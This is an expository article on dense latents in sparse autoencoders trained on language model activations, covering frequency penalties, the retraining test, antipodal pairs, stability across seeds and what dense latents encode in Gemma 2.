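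The effect on training is easiest to see in the thresholds of a JumpReLU SAE. Under an ordinary L0 penalty, each activation adds $\lambda$ to the loss, so a latent's threshold settles where the weakest activations above it reduce the reconstruction error by $\lambda$ each. Differentiating the new penalty shows that an extra activation now adds $\lambda(1 + 2p_i/\nu)$. For $\nu = 0.1$, this is $11\lambda$ for a latent with a density of 0.5, but only $1.2\lambda$ for one with a density of 0.01. The dense latent's threshold therefore rises, and it no longer activates on tokens where it previously made a small contribution.

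A simpler option would be to penalise the squared frequencies alone. Smith and colleagues rejected it because it is too lenient with rare latents. For $M$ latents,

$$\sum_i p_i^2 = M\left(\bar{p}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)\right),$$

so at a fixed mean density $\bar{p}$, minimising this sum means minimising the variance of the densities. The histogram would lose its rare latents as well as its dense ones. Keeping the L0 term ensures that no activation ever costs less than $\lambda$.

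### Weighting interpretability by frequency

Smith and colleagues used automated interpretability scores to test whether the penalty improved the latents. A language model reads examples of text that activate a latent to different degrees, along with some that don't activate it, and writes an explanation of the latent. It then reads unlabelled examples and uses the explanation to estimate how strongly each one activates the latent. The score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true activations.

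Researchers had usually averaged these scores over all latents equally. Smith and colleagues argue that a latent's score should count in proportion to how often the latent is active, because someone who looks at the latents active on a typical piece of text will run into the frequent ones again and again. If latent $i$ has score $q_i$, the weighted average is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

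This is the average score of the active latents, counting each latent once for every token on which it is active. In the earlier example of an SAE whose forty dense latents account for a fifth of all activity, suppose the dense latents score 0.1 and all the others score 0.7. The plain average is then 0.699, and the weighted average is 0.58.

Smith and colleagues also describe an extreme case. Suppose an SAE uses $N$ latents to reconstruct an $N$-dimensional activation vector completely, and each of its other latents detects one particular pair of adjacent tokens. With 131,072 latents and 2,304 dimensions, over 98% of the dictionary is easy to explain. If the pair detectors score 0.9 and the rest score zero, the plain average is 0.88. But if all 2,304 uninterpretable latents are active on every token, along with one pair detector, the weighted average is only 0.0004. Nobody would choose such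 an SAE in practice because its L0 would be absurdly high, but it shows that the plain average can be high even when almost all the latents active on any token are uninterpretable.

Since densities depend on the text, so does the weighted score, which makes scores from different datasets hard to compare.

### What the penalty changed

Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They tried two values of the frequency scale, aiming to suppress latents active on more than about 10% of tokens, and compared the results with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs.

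The high-frequency end of the histogram largely disappeared, while the rest kept its shape. Reconstruction was slightly worse than for standard JumpReLU SAEs at the same L0, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. At least in this layer of this model, JumpReLU therefore kept the advantage that Rajamanoharan and colleagues had feared it would lose.

The interpretability results were more mixed. Unweighted average scores showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK SAEs scored slightly higher at some values of L0. When scores were weighted by how often each latent activates, SAEs with the new penalty tended to do better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs scored highest at low L0. The weighted score fell as L0 rose for nearly all the SAEs, but those with the new penalty became more interpretable again at high L0. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for this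 increase.

Frequent latents were less interpretable than rare ones at every level of sparsity, but the SAEs with the new penalty still had some latents that were both frequent and interpretable. Smith and colleagues did not claim that their penalty was better overall. They had not tested it on practical tasks such as steering a model or classifying its inputs, and they doubted whether removing frequent latents was the right aim.

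### The dispute over splitting

A commenter on the post objected that the frequent latents might be basis directions of a truly dense subspace, or of a common feature with several dimensions, in which case they should be active often and look uninterpretable individually. Splitting them into rarer latents could raise the interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the features the model uses. The post's conclusion raises a similar possibility, that the penalty may only split each frequent latent into several equally uninterpretable ones, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug". It adds that Gated SAEs might be doing this too, in which case their lower counts of frequent latents in 2024 were not evidence of better latents.

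The objection would hold, for example, if a signal were present on half of all tokens, always along the same direction. An SAE could represent it with fifty latents that share this direction but respond to different kinds of text, each active on 1% of tokens. The reconstruction and the L0 would be unchanged, but the penalty with $\nu = 0.1$ would drop from $3.0\lambda$ to $0.55\lambda$. Each fragment would probably be easier to explain than the original latent, since an explanation such as "legal documents" would predict its activity fairly well. Weighting the scores by frequency would not correct for this, because the fragments together have the same weight as the latent they replaced. If their scores were higher, the weighted average would rise, even though the SAE would no longer show that there is only one signal.

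The other way to make a latent rarer is to raise its threshold, but this discards a substantial part of a truly dense signal. For example, suppose a latent represents the positive half of a signal that follows a standard Gaussian distribution. Getting the latent's density below 0.1 requires a threshold of about 1.28 standard deviations, which excludes about 35% of that half's squared size. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, the frequent latents largely disappeared and reconstruction got only slightly worse. Either those latents contributed little to reconstruction or other latents made up for most of their contribution. Cunningham and Conerly remark that dense latents have a higher than average impact on reconstruction, which makes the second explanation more plausible. The replacements could still be either fragments of one signal or separate features that the dense latent had wrongly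 combined.

The reader also called the penalty ad hoc. An ordinary sparsity penalty relates to the length of the shortest description of the activations, but it was unclear how the spread of the densities related to any such principle. A rough calculation supports this complaint. Recording whether a latent with a density of 0.5 is active takes 1 bit per token, while recording the same for fifty independent latents with a density of 0.01 takes about 4 bits. The frequency penalty therefore favors the longer description. The extra 3 bits are useful only if the fifty latents represent different properties of the text rather than pieces of one signal.

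The authors replied that this kind of pathology was quite plausible. They had shared the penalty as a proof of concept for others to build on, and would have checked it more carefully if they had been continuing SAE research. They defended ad hoc training methods, saying that these have often worked well in machine learning when the evaluation measures what researchers care about. The reader accepted this but doubted that automated interpretability scores meet that condition.

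I find the reader's last point hard to answer with the evidence in the post.

The scores are higher for latents that are easy to describe, whether or not the model uses them. Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features either. In a synthetic test with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only the most frequent features.

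Stability across training runs is more informative. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same subspace of frequent latents, but not the same individual latents. This fits the reader's suggestion that the individual latents are interchangeable basis directions. Retraining an SAE after removing that subspace from the activations is a more direct test of whether training causes the frequent latents.

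### The penalty in Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind later used a version of the penalty in a public release. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The collection also includes skip transcoders, which have a separate linear path for part of the signal.

The main sparsity penalty in these SAEs pulls the number of active latents on each token towards a target $L_0^\star$:

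$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(\|f(x)\|_0 - L_0^\star\right)^2 .$$

This penalty squares the number of latents active on a token, so it differs from the one that squares frequencies. McDougall and colleagues also add a secondary penalty targeting high-frequency latents, whereas the March 2025 experiment replaced the ordinary penalty with a frequency-based one.

The main penalty may slightly favour dense latents, because its average over tokens grows with the variance of the number of active latents. A latent with a density of 0.5 adds 0.25 to that variance, while fifty independent latents with a density of 0.01 each add 0.495 in total. A latent that is active on every token adds nothing. The secondary penalty must also offset any such preference, although real latents are not independent and the size of the effect is unclear.

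McDougall and colleagues measured densities on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They could eliminate every latent with a density above 10% by using an "aggressive version" of the secondary penalty. They scored interpretability by giving a language model an explanation of a latent and asking it to pick out the sequences that activate that latent. In SAEs for the 1-billion-parameter model, latents that activated more often were slightly less interpretable, in line with the earlier results.

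Their evaluation does not compare otherwise identical SAEs trained with and without the secondary penalty, so it cannot separate the penalty's effect on reconstruction or interpretability from the effects of the other changes in the release. It does show that a developer can remove the dense end of the histogram with little difficulty. An SAE trained this way may have no dense latents even if Gemma 3 contains dense signals, so anyone looking for those signals would need an SAE trained without the penalty or a method that works directly on the activations.

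## Retraining after the dense subspace is removed

Sun and colleagues removed the directions of one SAE's dense latents from the activations, then trained a new SAE in the ordinary way, with the penalty unchanged. The new SAE should also have dense latents if SAE training produces them on any data, but few or none if they depend on something in the removed directions.

### The test on Gemma 2 2B

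The test uses layer 25, the last of the model's 26 layers. Sun and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream there, using 1 billion tokens of web text, and picked out the latents with a density above 0.1. The directions of these latents span a subspace. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same subspace, then

$$x' = x - UU^\top x$$

is the activation vector with everything in that subspace set to zero. They trained a second SAE on these reduced vectors. For comparison, they took an equally large set of latents that were not dense, removed the subspace of those from the original activations, and trained a third SAE. They did all this for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

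At both sizes, the third SAE still had dense latents, but the second had few. Sun and colleagues write in one passage that the second SAE learned "virtually no" latents with a density above 0.1, and in another that it had "much fewer" of them. Since TopK fixes the sum of the densities, the activity had moved to latents that fire less often.

The removed subspace was probably small. A public SAE for the same layer has about 105 dense latents, which span at most 5% of the 2,304 dimensions. A sparse feature with a random direction would keep over 95% of its squared length, so nearly all of the sparse features were still present in the second SAE's input.

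The third SAE shows that removing just any hundred or so directions does not suppress dense latents. But the comparison probably also removed far less variance than the main test, because a latent with a density of 0.4 has about 60 times the variance of one with a density of 0.004 if both are equally strong when active. A stricter comparison would remove enough other directions to match the variance removed in the main test. The difference could matter, because *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, 2025), a workshop paper that preceded the main study, reports that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance. The main study found this alignment for only one pair of latents, which reconstructs most of the first principal component, so high variance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

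Sun and colleagues also checked whether dense latents disappear with longer training. Their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps, which rules out incomplete SAE training as the explanation. This is weaker evidence that dense latents belong to the language model, because a side effect of the training objective can be just as persistent. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 for between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of latents that almost never reappeared in another run fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. That share persists with longer training, even though which of these latents an SAE learns depends on its random starting point.

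The last two layers of Gemma 2 2B have more dense latents than the middle layers, and many of these late latents relate to the model's output. A retraining test at a middle layer, such as layer 12, would therefore be a useful addition.

### Antipodal pairs

Most of the very frequent latents have a partner that points in almost the opposite direction. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compare each latent $i$ with every other latent $j$, multiply the cosine similarity of their encoder weights by that of their decoder weights, and keep the largest product:

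$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\;\cos\!\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\big)\cdot\cos\!\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\big).$$

Take four latents in two dimensions:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Product with latent 1 | Score $s_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | – | 0.96 |
| 2 | (−0.96, 0.28) | (−1, 0) | (−0.96) × (−1) = 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.17 | 0.48 |
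| 4 | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 × (−0.6) = 0 | 0.48 |

Latents 1 and 2 form an antipodal pair. Latents 3 and 4 score 0.48 with each other, but both of their cosines are positive (0.8 and 0.6). Two latents that point the same way can therefore also score high, and two identical latents would score 1. Sun and colleagues checked for this and found that scores near 1 occurred only when both cosines were close to −1.

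The score rises strongly with density. Most dense latents score above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. Sun and colleagues found the same trend in TopK SAEs for layer 11 of GPT-2 and layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and in a JumpReLU SAE for layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, so the trend isn't specific to one activation function, model or layer.

The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* adds that the two latents in a pair are never active together. This follows from the encoder. Suppose a ReLU SAE has two latents with encoder directions $w$ and $-w$ and biases $b_1$ and $b_2$. Both are active only if $-b_1 < w \cdot x < b_2$, which is impossible unless $b_1 + b_2$ is positive. If both biases are zero or negative, one latent is active when $w \cdot x$ is high, the other is active when it is low, and neither is active in between.

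*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) uses data that vary along a single line to explain why an SAE's training objective can favor a pair of latents, even when the bias could shift the whole signal above zero for a single latent. This objective adds the sum of the activations to the reconstruction error and does not allow negative activations. Suppose the signal is spread evenly between −1 and 1. A single latent can represent all of it if the bias is −1, but its average activation is then 1. With a bias of 0 and one latent for each sign, the average total activation is only 0.5. The pair therefore gives a lower loss, and each latent has a density of 0.5. For a signal that is zero on 99% of tokens and positive on the rest, the best bias is 0, and a second latent is unnecessary.

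The pairing therefore results from how SAEs work. A high score suggests that the activations vary in both directions around a typical value, and counting the two latents as two features of the network would be a mistake. The dense subspace may have only about half as many important dimensions as there are dense latents.

### The same subspace from different seeds

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the dense subspace also recurs across random seeds, although its individual latents do not. This agreement is surprising because two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 2,304-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of only about 4%.

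Two seeds can learn the same subspace but different latents, because the latents can be rotated within it. In 20 dimensions, one seed might place 20 antipodal pairs of latents along one set of perpendicular axes, and another seed might use a randomly rotated set. Both sets span the same space, but a typical latent from the first seed has a cosine similarity of only a little under 0.5 with the closest latent from the second. This is well below the 0.7 that most of the 2026 studies require for a match.

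Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern among latents that rarely activate. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token, and counted how often each latent had a match in the other runs. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The latents that failed to recur were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Together, though, the latents that failed to recur spanned much the same subspace in every run. That subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, so a good deal of overlap would occur by chance, and the finding is weaker than it would be for a subspace with 5% of the full dimension.

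Their synthetic data show this more clearly. They drew 80 features with generic directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 from a single plane, and made 8 of the 100 active at a time. SAEs recovered the 80 reliably. Latents for the other 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, though the subspace they spanned stayed similar. All 100 features were sparse, with an average density of 8%. So although one would expect a dense subspace to produce a stable subspace with unstable latents, many sparse features crowded into a few dimensions can produce the same result.

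The choice of SAE also affects how much the latents vary between runs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the simplest case, a single dominant direction. In the middle layers of their models, massive activations put 70–99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that component with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel each other in other directions. For example, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at a strength of 0.83, add up to about (1, 0). TopK doesn't penalize strength, so the only disadvantage of the second solution is that it uses an extra one of the K active latents. In five models, only 5–11% of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had a match in another run, compared with 47–63% of all latents.

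Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction from the activations, much as Sun and colleagues did with a whole subspace, retrained their SAEs, and added the direction back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of important latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. They could get nearly the same effect without removing the direction. In GPT-2, penalizing the sum of the activations raised the share from 6% to 95% and changed L0 and reconstruction error by less than 1%.

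Differences in individual latents between seeds may therefore come more from TopK than from the network. Making the latents agree across seeds doesn't prove that they are the network's own features, since a penalty on strength may only lead every seed to the same convenient set of axes.

Gemma 2 2B was one of the models whose important latents already recurred, at a rate of 87%. At layer 13, Delisle and Tan found two latents that were closely aligned with the first principal component and present in every run. They are probably an antipodal pair like the one Sun and colleagues found along that component. If so, training produces much the same latents along at least one line in the dense subspace each time. Most of the other latents in this study need not be dense. In Llama 3.1 8B, the latents that jointly reconstruct the dominant direction are active almost exclusively on the first token.

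Firing frequency alone is a poor predictor of which latents recur. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict recurrence for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, from measurements on a single SAE. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, firing frequency scored 0.61, while a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary scored 0.82. They had expected latents in crowded regions to recur less often, because those regions would leave room for rotation, but these latents recurred more often.

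Lim and colleagues also argue against the idea that recurring latents are arbitrary members of a shared subspace. A stable latent and its match in another run were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best match had almost no correlation with the stable latent. This evidence is convincing for latents that have a match, but most of the dense latents in the workshop paper lack one, so the two results are compatible. None of the 2026 studies analyzes latents with a density above 0.1 separately. Someone should repeat the workshop comparison with a magnitude penalty.

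### What else could pass the test

The retraining test gives good evidence against the explanation that SAEs produce dense latents whatever activations they receive. It gives much less information about what the removed subspace contained. The ablation deletes everything in the subspace, so the result would be the same whatever in it caused the dense latents.

Many sparse features packed into a small subspace could be such a cause. For example, if 4,000 features, each with a density of 1%, share a 20-dimensional subspace, an average of 40 are active at once. An SAE with one latent per feature would then need about 40 active latents. With 20 antipodal pairs, it could reconstruct the whole subspace using at most 20, and the paired latents would be active on a large share of tokens. Removing the subspace would eliminate these dense latents, and retraining would not bring them back. The experiment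 would therefore have given the same result even if the network had no dense features.

This extreme case is unlikely in a trained network, because later layers could hardly recover the features. With random directions, 40 active features in 20 dimensions produce noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, larger than the signal of 1. More plausibly, features might lie mostly outside the subspace and share a small component inside it. Suppose each feature that represents a particular noun has 10% of its squared length in a common direction. Dense latents would capture that component, and after its removal an SAE could still find the features from the other 90%. Later layers might use the common component as a general signal for nouns, in which case it seems fair to call it a dense feature, or they might not use it. The retraining test gives the same result in both cases.

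A dictionary that is too small could have a similar effect. If the network has many more features than the SAE has latents, the leftover features add up to a background present on every token, and a few dense latents may be the most efficient way to reduce the error. Dense latents persisted when the dictionary was doubled to 32,768 latents, but this is weak evidence against the explanation, since Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries a thousand times that size.

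A third possibility is that some very frequent latents only correct for the constant offset of the activations. Setting a subspace to zero removes this offset along with any variation around it, so these latents would vanish too. Replacing the subspace with its average value would be a better test because it leaves the offset in place.

Recurrence across seeds does not show which of these explanations is correct. Runs with different seeds all receive the same activations, so a prominent subspace is likely to recur whatever its cause.

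### Controls with known or untrained features

The most direct control would be to run the whole procedure on artificial activations made only of sparse features. If the first SAE had no dense latents, the "noisy sum" explanation would be much less convincing. If it had some and they disappeared after ablation, passing the test would not be evidence of dense features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides a suitable standard model with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of those features are arranged in hierarchies. A researcher would need to keep every feature's density well below 0.1 and try several values of K, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 makes SAEs mix features.

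An even simpler control would use random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. These vectors contain no features beyond their variances. An SAE trained on them might put dense antipodal pairs along the directions of highest variance, or it might cover those directions with many rarer latents. If it learned the dense pairs, Sun and colleagues' result could follow from the covariance alone.

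The closest thing to a published control is an experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents collapsed, but automated interpretability scores could still be high, so those scores should be treated with caution. They did not report how many latents were dense, and nobody seems to have published the retraining test on an untrained network. An untrained network still receives information about tokens and their positions, so a few dense latents in it would not be surprising. It would be useful to test whether a trained copy has more dense latents, and whether they lie in a different subspace.

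## What dense latents encode in language models

Removing one small subspace removes most dense latents, but the retraining test leaves open what that subspace contains. Sun and colleagues looked for an answer by comparing dense latents with things a language model plausibly has to keep track of, such as how far it is into a sentence. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2, and took an SAE with about 16,000 latents at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. They arrived at six classes, each with an automated test:

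| Class | What the test measures for a dense latent | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from a text boundary, in either direction | 0.4 |
| Meaningful-word | How well the type of word predicts whether the latent is active (AUC) | 0.75 |
| Context-binding | Share of changes under steering that go the intended way | 0.75 |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most affected output tokens that start with the same character | 0.9 |
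| Nullspace | Share of the encoder direction that lies in the ten weakest output directions | 0.2 |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity with the first principal component | 0.75 |

A few latents passed the tests for two classes, and Sun and colleagues assigned each one to the class whose test they trusted more. They trusted the test for position in the whole text most and the test for the principal component least. The evidence also varies in strength, because they changed the activations and observed the output for only two classes, context-binding and nullspace. The evidence for the other four comes from correlations or from the weights.

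### Position and word type in the early layers

To find position latents, Sun and colleagues projected the residual stream onto each dense latent's decoder direction at every token of 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They ranked the tokens by this projection and by their distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text, then correlated the rankings. Correlating ranks doesn't require the relationship to be linear. With about five million tokens, a correlation at the cut-off of 0.4 can't be sampling noise, but it is modest, since one ranking accounts for only 16% of the variance in the other. The cut-off is less arbitrary than it seems because the position latents stood out from the rest in visible groups.

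Latents that track the sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, and latents that track position in the whole text occur throughout the network. One paragraph latent in layer 5 did not respond to extra line breaks that Sun and colleagues inserted for formatting, which suggests that it tracks actual paragraphs rather than line breaks.

Sentence and paragraph latents are hard to tell apart. Paragraphs usually end with a full stop, so a token's distance from the start of its sentence correlates with its distance from the start of its paragraph. Sun and colleagues add that the SAE may have learned mixtures of two position signals. Such a mixture can fail the test even when the subspace contains both signals. For example, suppose two independent signals of equal variance lie along perpendicular directions, and each correlates at 0.5 with its own distance. A latent halfway between them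 correlates at only about 0.35 with either distance, which is too low to pass.

Meaningful-word latents are also most common in early layers. Sun and colleagues recorded which dense latents were active on about 200,000 tokens of the Brown Corpus, a collection of English text with a part-of-speech label for every word. Single categories such as verbs or articles did not predict a latent's activity well. Combining nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one category of "meaningful words" improved the prediction, giving an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers (0.5 is chance).

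An AUC of 0.8 leaves plenty of exceptions. When the predictor and the outcome are both yes-or-no,

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + a - b),$$

where $a$ is the share of meaningful words among the tokens on which the latent is active, and $b$ is their share among the other tokens. For example, 90% and 30% give an AUC of 0.8. One pair in layer 2 shows how loose the fit can be. In a sample text, one latent was active on meaningful words, and its opposite was active on words such as "the" and "in", but also on proper nouns, which belong to the meaningful words. Meaningful words are also rarer and longer than words like "of", so a direction that tracks word frequency might pass the same test.

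### Context-binding latents

In the middle layers, some dense latents stay active over long runs of consecutive tokens, and position does not explain these runs. Within one text, such a latent seems to have a very specific meaning, but that meaning changes from text to text. For example, in one text, latent 7541 in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, and its antipodal partner, latent 2009, was active on the search for a buyer. In another text, they were active on healthcare and a press conference, respectively.

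Sun and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to explain latent 7541 from five examples at a time. When all five came from the same text, the explanations were often specific, and one named the band Greta Van Fleet. When the examples came from different texts, the explanations became vague, such as "specific, named entities or concepts within a larger domain".

These explanations could simply overfit the text they came from, so Sun and colleagues also tested whether the directions influence what the model writes. For each antipodal pair, the experiment ran as follows:

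1. Gemma 2 2B read at least 400 tokens of a text. The researchers collected the phrases, at least five tokens long, on which each of the two latents was active.
2. The model continued the text without any intervention.
3. It continued the text twice more, with steering towards one latent and then towards the other. Steering meant deleting whatever the activation vector contained along the pair's directions, then adding the chosen latent's direction at twice the strength it had shown earlier in that text.
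4. Gemini compared each continuation with the collected phrases and decided whether it was closer to those of the first latent, closer to those of the second, or unclear.

The unsteered continuation may already favour one of the two topics, so Sun and colleagues measured success only on flips, the cases where steering changed the judge's verdict. If steering only made the text more random, about half of the flips would go the intended way. For several pairs in the middle layers, more than 75% did, and one pair in layer 13 reached 81.5%. The plot includes only pairs with at least 40 flips. With 40 flips, chance alone would produce a success rate of at least 75% in about one pair in a thousand.

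They then repeated the judging with phrases from other texts. For the 11 pairs with the best steering results, in layers 12 to 17, the judge called 2% to 5% of the continuations unclear when the phrases came from the same text and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

This is a problem for the usual way of labelling latents, which assumes that a direction means the same thing wherever it is active. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is about the bridge in every text, so phrases from one text should help a judge recognise its influence in another. Phrases from one text mostly did not help the judge recognise the influence of the context-binding pairs in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions may work like registers that hold whichever topic is current in the text. That would also explain their density, since a text nearly always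 has a current topic.

The experiment does not rule out a fixed but abstract meaning. Suppose one direction stands for the main subject of a text and its opposite for the surrounding circumstances. Steering towards the first would bring up casinos in one text and healthcare in another. A judge given phrases about healthcare would see no connection to a continuation about casinos, although the direction meant the same thing in both texts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude general features of this kind. Shared vocabulary may also explain part of the gap, because a continuation naturally resembles phrases from its own text. Running the same two comparisons on sparse latents with well-understood meanings would show how large a gap to expect.

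A further experiment could present the same two topics in both orders. If the directions are slots that fill in order of appearance, the two latents should swap topics. If each direction has an abstract meaning such as "main subject", the order should matter less.

Even under the abstract reading, one would need to know both such a latent's label and the text to tell what the model is currently representing. This may be one reason frequent latents get low automated interpretability scores, which depend on a single explanation holding across many texts.

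### The first letter of the next token

In the final layer, layer 25, some latents raise or lower the scores of many next tokens that start with the same letter. To find these "alphabet latents", Sun and colleagues multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the model's output weights and listed the 100 tokens it promotes most and the 100 it suppresses most. For 114 latents, at least 90% of the tokens on one of these lists began with the same character. Of these latents, 21 are dense, about a fifth of all dense latents in the layer. Alphabet latents are dense only in this layer.

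The other 93 are often more specific. For example, the dense latent for B has related latents that are active less often, such as one for tokens starting with "br", which is active on 0.6% of tokens. Sun and colleagues attribute this to broad features splitting into narrower ones.

The densities of the dense alphabet latents don't fit well with the idea that each one predicts the next letter. The latent for U is active on 11% of tokens, but far fewer than 11% of English words begin with U. The latents may be making small adjustments to the scores of tokens that are unlikely anyway, many of which are short fragments such as "UA" or "UF". The test uses only weights, so it doesn't show how much these adjustments affect the predictions.

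### The nullspace and the model's confidence

The nullspace latents have the best-understood mechanism of the six classes. They affect the model's confidence in its prediction but hardly change the ranking of candidate tokens.

After the last layer, the model rescales the activation vector to a standard length and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of scores, called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If $x$ has $d$ entries, the logits are

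$$\ell = W_U\,\frac{x}{\text{rms}(x)}, \qquad \text{rms}(x) = \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives a set of perpendicular directions in the residual stream, ordered by how strongly $W_U$ amplifies them. $W_U$ maps the weakest of these directions almost to zero, so they span an approximate nullspace. A component along such a direction contributes almost nothing to the logits directly, but it makes the residual vector longer, so the final normalization shrinks the other components more.

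Let $n$ be a direction that $W_U$ erases completely and write $x = s + c\,n$, with $s$ perpendicular to $n$. The logits become

$$\ell = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{W_U s}{\sqrt{\|s\|^2 + c^2}}.$$

As $c$ grows, all the logits shrink by the same factor. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 0 when $c$ is zero:

| $c$ relative to the length of $s$ | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
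| 0 | 4, 2, 0 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 0.64 bits |
| 1 | 2.8, 1.4, 0 | 76.8%, 18.7%, 4.5% | 0.95 bits |
| 1.73 | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 1.20 bits |
| 3 | 1.3, 0.6, 0 | 55.1%, 29.3%, 15.6% | 1.41 bits |

The first token stays the most likely throughout, but the entropy, which measures the prediction's uncertainty, more than doubles. The maximum entropy for three tokens is 1.58 bits.

The example also shows how to test for this mechanism. If a direction affects the prediction only through the rescaling, deleting it should have no effect when the scale is frozen. In the third row, deleting the component along $n$ shortens the vector, so the logits return to 4, 2 and 0, and the entropy falls from 1.20 to 0.64 bits. If we delete the component but still divide by the old value of $\text{rms}(x)$, the logits stay at 2, 1 and 0, and the entropy stays at 1.20 bits.

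Researchers had found signals in these weak directions before anyone connected them with dense latents. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied the weakest 5% of directions in Meta's Llama 2 models and called the signals there "dark". The experiments pointed to a role in attention sinks, rather than supporting the initial idea that a model might store long-range information in these directions, where it would not disturb the next prediction. An attention head must distribute a fixed total of attention over the preceding tokens even when none is relevant, and it usually puts the surplus on the first token.

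In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, an early layer adds a very large, almost entirely dark vector to the first token. Removing dark signals from that token alone clearly damaged the model's predictions. Cancedda also swapped dark signals between the other tokens of different texts, but restoring the original signals brought no comparable improvement. Most other weak directions mattered much less, and deleting the next-weakest 25% after layer 12 raised the average loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

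*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) showed that models also use the nullspace to regulate confidence. It studied "entropy neurons", a few neurons in the last layer that have large output weights but hardly favour any token over another. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, would normally shrink weights that do nothing useful, so the size of these weights suggested that the neurons had a hidden function.

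The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, and its last dozen or so singular values are close to zero. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to the corresponding directions. Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, first normally and then with the normalisation scale frozen. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and for some of these, freezing the scale removed most of the effect. Entropy neurons also appear in several other models, including Llama 2 7B and an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

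These neurons seem to protect the model against confident mistakes. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences containing a 100-token passage repeated once. The model became very confident during the repetition, and several entropy neurons changed their activity. When the researchers kept the strongest neuron from raising its activation above its earlier average, entropy fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, this neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

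Sun and colleagues looked for the same signal in the dense latents of layer 25. For each latent, they measured the fraction of its encoder direction's length that lies in the ten weakest directions of $W_U$. This fraction would be about 0.07 for a random direction. Only 0.4% of latents exceed the cut-off of 0.2, but three quarters of those are dense, and they include 40% of the layer's dense latents. The cut-off is lenient, because a latent that just reaches it has 96% of its squared length outside the ten directions.

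They then removed the information along the decoder direction of each latent with a share above 0.3 and measured the change in the entropy of the predictions. Some of these latents, notably latent 14325, had much larger effects than 50 randomly chosen ones. Removing the direction of this latent and its partner, 13748, lowered the entropy. The effect was much smaller when they froze the normalisation scale, as in the three-token example. The combined activation of the pair also correlates strongly with entropy across tokens.

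The comparison with random latents is weak evidence on its own, because most random latents are sparse and there is probably less variation to remove along their directions. The frozen-scale result is more convincing, since it compares the same direction with itself. It also fits the density of these latents, because the model needs some level of confidence for every prediction.

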